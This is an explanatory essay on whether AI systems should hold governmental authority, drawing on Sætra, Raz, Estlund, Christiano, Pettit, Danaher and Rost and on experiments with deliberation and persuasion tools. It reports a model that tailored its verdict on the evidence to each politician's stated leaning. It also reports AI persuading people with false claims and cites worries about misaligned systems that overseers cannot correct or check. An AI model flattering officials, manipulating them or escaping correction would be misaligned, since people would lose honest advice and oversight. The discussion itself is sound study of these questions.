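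Sætra words the objection about legitimacy as a prediction about public opinion, but a popular government might still lack the right to rule. He addresses this deeper problem mainly by pointing out that Hobbes and the instrumentalists did not base legitimacy on participation, which leaves the dispute open.

Another objection is that computers have no morality and so shouldn't make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra replies that this rule would have absurd implications, because it would forbid self-driving cars and even brake assist. But brake assist doesn't exercise government authority, so someone could accept it and still refuse to let software order a town's evacuation. Sætra's stronger reply is that nobody tests politicians for morality before they take office, and that a machine may lack the vices that power encourages.

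He accepts a loss of transparency: "Lack of understandability is the price for better decisions." Politicians already rely on economists whose calculations they can't follow, and he thinks they could judge an AI system by its results too. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* partly supports him, arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. But a resident who wants to contest an evacuation order needs to know the reasons for that order, which the system's overall record doesn't provide, however good it is.

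The remaining objection is that nobody would clearly be responsible for the system's mistakes. Sætra suggests holding its producers legally responsible, or creating a human council to oversee it. Another reply is that accountability matters mainly because it prevents repeated mistakes, and engineers can correct an error in every copy of a system at once. But every copy can also make the same error until someone notices it.

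Sætra's conclusion depends on safeguards. People must keep democratic control over the society's values and direction. The state must monitor the system for bias and other failures, and be able to intervene or return to human decision-making. He notes that many machine-learning models failed during Covid-19 because they had learned from normal behaviour. He also requires close supervision because companies build real AI systems for profit, so putting a system in power partly puts its creators in power.

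These conditions are hard to meet because the council would have to supervise a system whose reasoning its members can't follow. It would have to judge the system by its results. That might work for flood deaths, which are easy to count, but less well for national strategy. Sætra also leaves several harms for other work, including discrimination, surveillance and the loss of individual freedom.

He has since sounded more cautious. A University of Oslo summary of the argument gives his view that people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it. In *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, an interview on the podcast Pondering AI, he said every society has some technocracy but advised against going "all out".

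### Why a better decision might bind people

Even if a system gives the best order, people may ask why they have to obey it. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes this as the problem of justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that an authority earns obedience by helping people do what they already have reason to do.

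The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out Joseph Raz's central test, the normal justification thesis. Someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on your own reasons by accepting their directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz adds that the directives should be based on reasons that already apply to you, and that they replace your own weighing of those reasons. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) explains a further requirement, the independence condition, which is that acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for yourself.

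In the flooded town, residents already have reasons to protect their children and keep the road clear for ambulances. At midnight each of them can see only the water at the end of the street. The system has readings from the gauges upstream, and it can send people out street by street so that the only bridge doesn't jam. Residents will probably do better by following its order than by looking out of the window and guessing. Most people also care more about surviving than about choosing when to leave. By Raz's test, the order therefore binds them, and the bridge would jam if they all treated it as one opinion among several.

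The result of the test can differ for other people in the same town. A retired river pilot may judge the water better than the system does. A dying man may care more about staying in his house than living a few weeks longer. And if the system saves the town by flooding a farmer's fields, its order serves the farmer only in the sense that he already had a moral reason to accept the loss.

Raz's test also compares an authority with people acting by themselves. The duty officer would pass it too, since she knows more about the river than most residents. The case for replacing her with the system must also show that residents would do better under its orders than under hers. This depends partly on trust, because an order clears the bridge only if people follow it. If they listen to the officer and ignore the system, she may be the better authority even though she is worse at predicting floods.

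*Against Deference to Authority* accepts Raz's focus on results but rejects full deference. It argues that people would do better to obey out of habit while remaining able to disobey. For example, residents should leave if water is coming in under the door, even if the system has given the all-clear. The same reasoning favours letting AI systems within government make default decisions rather than final ones.

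### What "reliably" requires

A system can make fewer mistakes than officials and still be worse at the job. Suppose that over 200 flood alerts, officers order ten needless evacuations and miss two floods, while the system orders two needless evacuations and misses three floods. The system makes five mistakes and the officers make twelve, but many people would accept eight more needless evacuations to avoid one more missed flood. Somebody has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters before anyone can call the system more reliable.

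The system also has to work in unusual conditions, when good decisions may matter most. The records it learned from may include many wet winters but no dam failures. Officials may handle a dam failure badly too, so this is a reason to compare both on rare emergencies, not to assume officials would do better.

People also need a way to tell that the system is better. According to Placani, Raz's account requires that people can form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. She doubts that this is always possible, because it may be unclear what the right reasons require, and because people may have no common scale for weighing a better result against deciding for themselves. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that epistocracy faces a similar problem because there is no way to identify politically competent voters. AI systems have an advantage here, since a ministry can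 test them on thousands of old cases before giving them any power. But the test only works if people agree on which of the old decisions were right, as they usually do for floods but often don't for school curricula.

### Who sets the aims

Sætra leaves the aims to people and has AI find the means. This division is hard to maintain, because many disagreements about values only appear in the details. A parliament can tell a system to protect lives and property, but the system still has to weigh damage to a farmer's field against damage to homes, and more data about the river wouldn't settle how much each is worth. Sætra acknowledges that technical questions are also political. Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, challenges the assumption that better data or more computing power would let AI take charge of politics.

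Misalignment can also undermine the case. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's test to automated decisions and asks what a system is trained to optimise. For example, a flood system trained to minimise insured losses would first protect the side of the river with more expensive property. Its orders would fail Raz's requirement that directives be based on reasons that apply to the people who must obey them. Cyr also warns about incomplete data, such as records that cover people on public assistance but not those with private insurance.

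Cyr distinguishes functional decisions from "existential" ones, where a community cares more about making the decision itself than about getting the right answer. He adds that which group an issue falls into depends on how people see it, not on the issue itself. For example, a town may treat flood defence as an engineering problem until the engineers propose abandoning its oldest street, and then want to make the decision itself.

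Some people would let AI systems reason about the aims too. In a discussion of an essay in Forethought's newsletter, one defender of giving power to wise and virtuous AI systems wrote that "we should hand off if we have guarantees of this". Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Such guarantees would be very hard to get, because checking that a system has better moral judgement than people requires a standard for good moral judgement, and people disagree most about the questions on which they would most want the system's help.

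### From one field to another

Sætra claims only that AI could be superior in certain areas, and success in one area may be weak evidence about another. Accurate flood predictions don't show that a system can decide well whether to rebuild damaged houses or pay their owners to move. A general-purpose model, unlike a specialised flood model, can work on both questions. But its flood predictions can be checked quickly and clearly, and there may be no comparable record for its decisions about rebuilding.

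Raz's account fits well with giving AI systems authority only where they decide better, because it lets authority vary with the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager who can assign an employee's work but may not have the authority to order something dangerous or immoral. An AI system could have authority to order evacuations during a flood but not to direct the rebuilding afterward. Giving it that authority too would require separate evidence, which might take twenty years to collect.

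## The case for AI as adviser while people decide

The flooded town has to choose between rebuilding the houses along the river and paying their owners to move. An AI system could estimate what each plan would cost and how often the river will flood again. Many supporters of AI in government would leave the choice itself to the town. They want AI to have only advisory authority, so that people still govern themselves, with its help.

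### Spreading power or concentrating it

In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders judge each use of AI in government by whether it spreads power or concentrates it. They want AI to strengthen individuals instead of automating a central authority's decisions.

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals court judge, began asking AI for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. Schneier and Sanders are open to this when independent judges choose their own models, but they worry that judges everywhere could come to rely on a product run by one large technology company.

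In legislatures, the same AI program can strengthen or weaken a legislator's independence, depending on how her office uses it. By the end of 2024, 20% of state legislative staff in the United States said they used AI, and another 40% were considering it. An office gives up power if it uses AI mainly to turn the party leadership's policies into bills, but a legislator who uses it to draft her own ideas depends less on lobbyists. AI can also help legislators understand what thousands of constituents think. The Scottish Parliament is funding Comhairle, an open tool for public deliberation. In Japan, member of parliament Takahiro Anno and his party, Team Mirai, build their own AI tools for engaging with voters.

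A use that passes this test can still make decisions worse. If every judge consults a different model, no company controls the courts, but the meaning of a statute may depend on which judge hears the case. Conversely, a single national flood model concentrates power in the agency that runs it but may save more lives than a hundred local ones.

### Choosing between values

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Andrew Sorota object to AI decisions for a different reason. In *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, a New York Times essay prompted by Albania's Diella, they write that algorithms can make government more efficient but "can't decide between competing values", which they see as the central task of democratic politics. They add that if an algorithm set budgets without explanation or appeal, people would feel as alienated as they do now and would have nobody to hold accountable.

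Taken literally, the claim about values is too strong. A language model asked whether the town should rebuild can weigh the owners' attachment to their homes against the taxpayers' money and pick a side. But, as with the farmer's field, more data can't show that its weights are the right ones. The system's weights come from its training and its makers, while residents who disagree with the council's weights can vote the council out. This is a good reason to leave the choice about the houses to people, but little reason to keep a person in charge of reading the river gauges.

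Schmidt and Sorota propose using AI to let more people take part instead. Their main example is vTaiwan, a public platform that Taiwan used after Uber's arrival in 2013 set taxi drivers against riders. vTaiwan adopted Pol.is, a tool that lets people post short statements and vote on each other's. It then groups the voters by opinion and shows where the groups agree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tools count votes on separate statements and make little use of the reasons behind the votes. Language models can also use those reasons.

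### Helping groups find common ground

The best-known attempt to do so is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system acts like a mediator who sees each side privately before proposing terms:

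1. About five people each write a short opinion in private, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading drafts.
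5. The people rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write new versions. The group ranks these and then chooses between the old winner and the new one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and asked one member of each to write the group's statement. These members received some training and were offered a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators.

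Group members also agreed with each other more after using the machine. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other. This gap grew by about eight percentage points after people used the machine, and did not change in groups that only read each other's opinions. Minorities kept their influence, as they made up 29% of members on average and their opinions carried 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms.

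A virtual assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, then discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

None of this shows that the groups reached better conclusions. The machine does not check facts, so five misinformed people could agree on a misinformed statement, and the virtual assembly had no expert witnesses. Agreement may also be the wrong goal. The whole town might sign a statement that the riverside "deserves a safe and proud future" and still not know whether to rebuild it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection from the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not want discussion to aim at consensus.

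Later trials gave AI a smaller role. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues had 1,173 Americans discuss policies such as live facial recognition in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. Groups that had used the chatbot justified their views better and made more effort to find agreement. About 62% of them scored above the median group from the video condition, whereas the written questions made no clear difference. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed. The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have scored arguments in its own style too highly, though the researchers checked its scores against a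 second model and checked 108 messages by hand.

Software can also moderate the discussion. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform manages the queue of speakers, keeps the group to its agenda and privately prompts quiet members to speak. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, according to its developers, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. In a randomised trial in Finland, people's opinions shifted about as much on the platform as with a human moderator, online or in person, and results from a trial in Nepal were mostly similar. The software seems to match human moderators at lower cost, which would let a small town hold discussions that only national governments could afford before. But some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), and if they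 stay away, the assembly will no longer represent the town.

### An AI representative for each citizen

Even a cheap assembly takes people's time. In 2018 the complexity scientist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would have a software agent that learns their political preferences. Someone who votes for a party because of its flood policy also gets its tax policy. Personal agents could vote on each policy separately, without citizens having to read every bill.

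Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, describes a system in which each citizen trains an agent on her opinions, her moral intuitions and how she would spend public money. The agent reads each bill and votes as she would. She decides how much freedom it has and can step in on any bill she cares about. The agents' combined votes decide each bill, although constitutional questions would need a separate procedure. Lavi worries that people could manipulate the agents through the media they read, and that hackers could expose how citizens vote. Lavi thinks the hardest problem is that the leaders who set up the system would then have to give up their power.

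This proposal goes beyond advice. If the agent votes whenever its owner does nothing, each of its votes is a default decision. A milder version could tell her how she would probably vote and wait for her to confirm, but then she would again have to deal with every bill.

It also depends on the agent predicting her choices correctly. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral dissertation, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (October 2026), tested this with choices that 267 volunteers made during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The volunteers chose between pairs of proposals, out of 67 from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Language models learned from the choices of half the volunteers, then predicted those of the other half from details such as age, education and political leaning. The four best models were right between 69% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They usually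 did better than a rule that assumes people always prefer their own side's proposals.

At 77% accuracy, an agent would still get nearly one vote in four wrong. These errors would not cancel out across millions of voters, as random errors mostly would, because the models predicted liberal and college-educated people more accurately. The totals would therefore represent everyone else less well. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's answer. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that language models are not ready for full systems of this kind. The figures come from older models such as GPT-3.5, which were given only a few facts about each person, and a current model that interviews the person it represents may do much better.

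Interviews do seem to help. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents interview their users and then join debates for them. Opinions that the agents wrote without an interview on the topic were more alike than those they wrote after one. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users can correct what their agent has said, but only 8 of 91 ever did. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but an agent that speaks while its user is away can easily misrepresent her without her noticing.

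Even an accurate agent has a further drawback. It votes based on the opinions its owner already had, when she might have changed her mind by deliberating herself. The people who used the Habermas Machine often changed theirs, which is much of the point of deliberating.

### Rules for officials who take AI advice

Ministries already use language models to find evidence, interpret it and draft policies. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, July 2026) offers five principles for this work. The table applies each one to the town's decision about its riverside houses.

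| Principle | What officials should do | In the flooded town |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Choose the model, data and infrastructure deliberately, and stay able to work without the model | Planners can still compare the two plans if the supplier withdraws its product |
| Rigour | Check what the model produces against original sources and expert judgement | An engineer compares the flood estimates with the gauge records |
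| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributes to | The head of planning signs the proposal and defends it in public |
| Fairness | Find out whom the model has left out and look for other sources | Staff visit tenants, who don't appear in the records of property owners |
| Transparency | Say how they used the model, in more detail if it affected the substance | The plan states that a model suggested which streets to abandon |

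Control matters most over the long run, because a ministry whose own expertise has faded can't easily reject the model's advice or change suppliers. The principles are sensible, but Fourie and colleagues do not test whether ministries that follow them make better decisions.

### When advice governs

The main objection to keeping AI as an adviser is that a minister can keep formal authority but lose real authority to the chatbot that frames her options.

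AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes how hard it is for outsiders to see how officials use chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for the accountable use of algorithms, asked his ministry for the prompts he had written as minister. The ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that capacity. But if he makes policy with thoughts that a chatbot helped him structure, it matters little whether he was using it as minister.

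The group also ran small tests with prompts that officials might write. In one, a language model drafted replies to two politicians' offices that had asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. The centre-left office mentioned worries about market concentration, and the model judged that the evidence favoured strong regulation. The centre-right office mentioned the burden on companies, and the model judged that the evidence favoured caution. It expressed medium confidence both times. The replies didn't conflict like this in every test, but when they do, an official who checks them for false statements may find none, and each politician will think the evidence supports their side.

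AI can also persuade people on purpose, and it now does so better than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, AI systems shifted people's agreement by about 14 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters shifted it by about eight, even though they had chosen the issues and the researchers had paid them to prepare. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

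AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This helps voters who have months before an election, but a minister may sign a decision before the effect fades.

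Unlike survey volunteers, ministers have staff, rivals and firm views of their own. The AI systems in these experiments also had instructions to persuade. Li and colleagues told their chatbot to stay neutral, and by the end of the trial its users had changed their opinions no more than people who had watched the video. An AI adviser's influence therefore depends heavily on who writes its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every politician has equal access to those models. By Schneier and Sanders's test, that would concentrate power without any official giving up a decision.

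### Several advisers and published advice

Ministers have always had persuasive advisers, and the usual protection is to have more than one. A minister could put the same question to several AI systems and ask one to argue for the option the others reject. AlgorithmWatch supports trying several prompts for each question. It also wants governments to compare how different officials use chatbots, since their memos may agree only because they wrote similar prompts.

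Buying AI advisers from different suppliers may not make them independent. Some people on Habermolt ran their own agents, presumably on a wider range of models, but those agents' opinions were just as alike as those of the site's own agents. Advisers are more likely to catch each other's mistakes if they have different evidence and instructions, and if some of them are people. The UAE Cabinet's 32 AI advisers may offer less protection against mistakes than 32 independent advisers would, because they draw on the same approved list of sources.

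Another reply is to publish the advice. If a ministry released its prompts and the answers, opponents could rephrase the question and see whether the conclusion changed. In Britain, New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, but the government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious". A duty to publish could push ministers to use private accounts, so it would have to cover those too.

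A ministry could also limit the length of AI advice. The persuasion experiments suggest that a one-page memo would remove much of the AI's persuasive advantage over a human adviser, although it would also leave out evidence the minister might need.

Some instrumentalists would reply that a minister does no harm by always following advice if it is excellent, because her decisions will be excellent too, and she can still refuse the advice when it is wrong. This assumes that she can tell when it is wrong, and that someone has checked that the advice is better than her own judgement.

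How much a government loses by keeping a person in charge depends on the decision. The town can take a year to decide about its riverside houses, so it loses little by waiting for the council to debate and vote. On the night of the flood, if the duty officer didn't read a recommendation in time, 3,000 people would still be in their homes.

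## The case that deciding well gives no right to rule

The case for letting an AI system order an evacuation during a flood is that it decides better than the duty officer. Proceduralists can accept that it does and still deny that this gives it a right to give orders. They would say the same if the system had made better decisions than the town council for ten years, on everything from evacuations to the riverside houses. A better record therefore can't settle the dispute, though it may weaken some of their arguments.

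### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts much of the case for rule by experts. He grants that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others which ones those are. He denies that these people should therefore have authority over everyone else.

A doctor may know which operation you need, but her right to perform it comes mainly from your consent, not her skill. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund proposes that nobody may rule others without a justification that everyone with a "qualified" point of view could accept. A qualified view can be wrong, but it can't be crazy or vicious, so a racist's objection to equal rights doesn't count. If the pope does know God's will, atheists who doubt this are mistaken, but they are neither crazy nor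 vicious, so by Estlund's standard the state still may not coerce them on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

Estlund still cares about results. He points out that if only fairness mattered, a town could replace its elections with coin flips, which treat everyone equally because nobody can influence the outcome. People reject this partly because they expect voters to do better than chance. He defends democracy on the grounds that, among the methods that people with many different reasonable views could accept, it is likely to make the best decisions.

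Part of his argument is that giving graduates extra votes would make citizens unequal. Under majority rule, someone who loses today's vote may win tomorrow's, but if graduates had extra votes, everyone else would be permanently subject to them. An AI system that ruled the whole town would not rank one resident above another in this way. Its rule would still need a justification, and residents could reasonably doubt its moral judgement or distrust the company that trained it.

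Such doubts are more reasonable for some decisions than for others. Anyone can compare ten years of flood warnings with the height of the river. *Estlund on Epistocracy* objects that Estlund's argument does not rule out every kind of rule by the knowledgeable, and authority over evacuations alone seems like a kind it might not rule out. But the choice about the riverside houses depends on values that no forecasting record can test.

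A democratic majority also bosses people around, as the economist Bryan Caplan told Estlund in a 2006 debate. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund replied that some bosses are legitimate, but that "because I know best" is never a good enough reason. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections would defeat democracy and every other plausible system. Estlund's answer is that majority rule needs less justification because it does not permanently place some citizens under others. Landa and Pevnick (2019) doubt that this answer carries over simply from direct democracy to representative government. The town's councillors rule everyone else between elections, so they differ less from experts than Estlund suggests.

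### An equal say that people can see

In *The Constitution of Equality*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democracy on public equality, the principle that a society must treat people as equals in ways they can see. People disagree about justice, so no government can show everyone that its policies are just. But it can settle disagreements through a process in which everyone visibly has an equal say. Christiano adds that people need basic liberal rights and a minimum of economic resources.

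Suppose an AI system gives every resident's interests equal weight and decides to buy out the riverside houses. An owner who loses her home cannot see that her interests counted as much as those of the families on the hill. If the council makes the same decision after a public debate, she may still think it unjust, but she knows that her vote in the council election counted as much as any hill resident's.

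An instrumentalist could reply that this equality is often superficial. Rich residents fund campaigns and many tenants don't vote, so a system that considered everyone's interests might treat tenants better than the council does. Christiano accepts that existing democracies fall far short of their ideals. The system could also publish the weights it gives to different interests, but that wouldn't let residents choose them.

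Christiano does allow unelected bodies to overrule a democratic decision in some cases. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) imagines a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. He argues that this decision has no authority, because it violates the equality that gave the legislature its authority. A court may strike it down if courts reliably catch such violations and leave other laws alone. He is not sure that American courts meet this standard. Even when a court does its job well, he thinks something is lost, because it would have been better for the legislature itself to decide properly.

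By the same reasoning, an AI system might have the authority to restore a voter whom officials had wrongly removed from the electoral roll. But that would not justify letting it choose between rebuilding the houses and buying them out. Both plans are compatible with public equality, so the choice belongs to the people who disagree about it.

### Power that nobody can check

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom means nobody has the power to interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. Rost applies this to AI, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent system would dominate citizens if they could not effectively challenge it.

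In Pettit's sense of freedom, farmers are not free if a river warden can flood any of their fields whenever he likes, even if he is kind and never does so without good reason. They still have to stay on good terms with him, and they have no protection if he changes or a worse warden takes over. To be free, they need ways to control him, such as rules he must follow, a court that hears complaints and a council that can dismiss him.

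An AI system that runs the floodgates could put the farmers in the same position. If the council can change the system's instructions, reverse its decisions and work the gates by hand, the farmers share control over it through the council. But if the last engineer who knew how to work the gates has retired, the farmers depend on the system continuing to behave well. Even if software has no will of its own and so cannot dominate anybody, the farmers would be at the mercy of whoever can change it, perhaps a supplier that updates it overnight.

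Pettit's view therefore supports making delegation revocable more than it supports banning it. Rost thinks revocability may not be enough if a system is vastly more capable than its overseers. When a human institution has too much unchecked power, reformers can narrow its mandate or replace its officials, but neither remedy would close the gap in ability that causes the problem here. The council could keep a legal right to override the system but be unable to use it.

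### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand how they are made. He objects that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder and so threatens the legitimacy of the decisions.

Danaher gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, which have stored goods wherever there was free shelf space, using barcodes and software to track each item's location. Workers knew that the system saved space and time, but they could not find anything without it. Danaher worries that citizens could end up in the same position with their government. He does not think it is enough for taxpayers to know that a program picks out likely tax evaders. He argues that if the state is to treat them as moral equals when it coerces them, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors the program relies on,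 though not every line of its code.

Such understanding is hard to provide because companies and governments keep many programs secret, machine-learning systems form their own rules from data, and each program usually interacts with many others written by different people. Language models can give reasons in plain words, but Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, warn that these models can produce plausible reasons for almost anything. An owner might receive a clear explanation of why she lost her house that has little to do with how the system decided.

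Danaher thinks governments have to weigh any loss of understanding against the benefits of these systems. He does not conclude that governments should get rid of them. The systems can collect taxes that pay for public services, and they may be fairer than officials. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, though Danaher does not endorse this argument.

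He also doubts the obvious remedies. If experts review each algorithm and explain it to the public, citizens have to trust the experts, which brings back the problem of rule by the knowledgeable. Giving every citizen a personal AI assistant might only add another system to defer to. He points to chess teams of the time that paired people with computers. Top players could be a liability on these teams because they overruled the computer too often.

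*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that secrecy is wrong for human rulers because of duties that do not seem to apply to algorithms in the same way, so critics need new arguments. This reply is weaker when a government has chosen to use the algorithm. If officials owe a homeowner an explanation for taking her house, they still owe her one after they buy software to make the decision.

### Which objections better AI could remove

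Rost points out that Robert Dahl's case against "guardianship", rule by people of superior knowledge and virtue, depends partly on human limits. A superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, might have the knowledge that Dahl found lacking in every human group. Its virtue is less certain, because it could be misaligned in ways that are harder to recognise than human corruption, and its owners would still have their own ambitions.

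Danaher's objection depends partly on the state of engineering. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see how a system reasons, from incomprehensibility, where they could see every step and still not follow it. Better tools could reduce opacity. Incomprehensible reasoning is more than difficult, since a diligent reader can follow even a judge's 200-page opinion. If a system governs better because it reasons in ways people can't, limiting it to reasoning they can follow would remove that advantage.

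In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund recounts Aristotle's view that a group usually decides better than its wisest member, much as several top students working together would beat the best one on a test. But Aristotle allowed that one person might be so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would add nothing, and that it would then be ridiculous for them to rule over that person. Anyone who defends democracy only because groups decide better than individuals would have to say the same of a sufficiently capable AI system.

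Estlund and Christiano do not have to say this, because they do not base the right to rule on being wisest. Pettit's objection becomes stronger as AI improves, because the greater ability that might answer Dahl's doubts about knowledge would also make the system harder for people to check.

### Finding out what people want

AI can also help citizens understand what they want without deciding for them. Revel and Pénigaud propose tools they call AI Reflectors, which go further than the Habermas Machine in getting people to question their own opinions. Each person writes their views on an open question, and a language model offers facts, arguments and other people's experiences that might change their mind. A model then summarises everyone's considered opinions, including the disagreements that remain. Revel and Pénigaud want citizens to use the summary as guidance, and call binding use of it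 "profoundly disempowering".

They argue that a group has no single will for a machine to discover, because different fair ways of counting the same opinions can give different results. Suppose seven councillors rank three plans for the riverside:

| Councillors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Rebuild | Buy out | Build a wall |
| Two | Buy out | Build a wall | Rebuild |
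| One | Build a wall | Buy out | Rebuild |

If councillors vote only for their first choice, rebuilding wins with four votes out of seven. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, buying out wins by nine points to eight. Both methods treat the councillors equally, and their rankings don't show which method gives the town's real preference. An AI summary has to settle such conflicts, often in a way that nobody can see.

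Elections have the same problem, and they still bind people. Revel and Pénigaud reply that voters can see how an election turns votes into a result, and everyone knows everyone else can see it. Citizens can also hold an elected government responsible and contest its decisions later. They cannot hold a language model responsible in the same way, because it has no stable commitments to answer for. A town could fix part of this by publishing the counting rule and making the council answer for the result.

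They also worry about deference. People normally authorise a government on conditions, but perhaps nobody would seem qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considers superintelligent. This worry is serious for the town's long-term plans, but less so for floods, where residents can see for themselves when the system was wrong.

### Rost's six requirements

Rost combines many of these objections into six requirements for giving an AI system authority. He applies them to a superintelligent system with a limited mandate. People could legally override the system and would have to reauthorise it at regular intervals. He also assumes that the system tries to do its job, so the failures he finds do not come from an AI that has turned against its makers.

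| Requirement | What it asks | Result for a superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a right to decide, as well as the ability? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Fails for now, but better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, and dependent on technical progress |
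| Non-domination | Can citizens effectively contest its power? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability itself, however engineers build the system. Better institutions might address two of the four failures. Several systems that check each other could reduce the damage when one fails, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of a mandate. But legislatures that saw the system doing well would keep giving it more to do, which would put pressure on those limits.

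Rost doubts that institutional design can repair the other two. On one influential view of legitimacy, a government must justify its power with reasons that citizens can assess, and he sees no way to do this when nobody can follow the reasons. It is also unclear what it would mean to contest a ruler's power if the ruler were always far more capable than the people challenging it.

Rost treats all six requirements as necessary, so failing any one is enough to reject a proposal. But he also grants that existing independent bodies do not meet them all perfectly, as his own examples show. National parliaments can object that a European Union law should be left to member states, but the European Commission may go ahead anyway. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a planned law on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support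 from national governments. By Rost's standard, the Commission should not have its powers either.

If the test is read that strictly, it would rule out nearly every workable institution, which is the fault Mulligan finds in Estlund's argument. Rost could instead ask for a minimum on each requirement, but he would then have to say what that minimum is. It would also be fairer to compare an AI system with the officials it would replace, and to let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. For example, a central bank that explains its decisions poorly still has to answer to legislators.

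Rost would reply that strengths can make up for weaknesses only if the checks are independent. For a superintelligent system they are not, because following its reasons, judging its performance and challenging its decisions all require overseers who can evaluate it for themselves. If they lose that ability, all three checks fail. His strict test therefore seems too demanding for a flood system whose forecasts an engineer can check, but much more reasonable for a system that nobody can check.

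### Could citizens authorise an AI by vote?

Instrumentalists point out that people in democracies already obey officials whom voters cannot remove. Judges overturn popular laws, and central bankers raise the cost of mortgages. Being unelected therefore does not by itself disqualify an AI system from holding authority. But lawyers can criticise a judge's reasoning, and anyone can compare inflation with a central bank's target, so these precedents mainly support AI authority where outsiders can check the decisions in similar ways.

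A vote also gives a simple answer to "what makes you boss?" Suppose 60% of the town's voters choose to let the AI system order evacuations for five years. Unlike a patient who agrees to treatment, the other 40% did not consent. But everyone had an equal say, as Christiano requires, and the system's authority no longer rests only on the claim that it makes the best decisions.

When the five years are up, residents know how often they left home for nothing and how many floods the system missed. They can then judge how the system has used its power when they vote a second time, either to renew its mandate or to give the job back to the duty officer.

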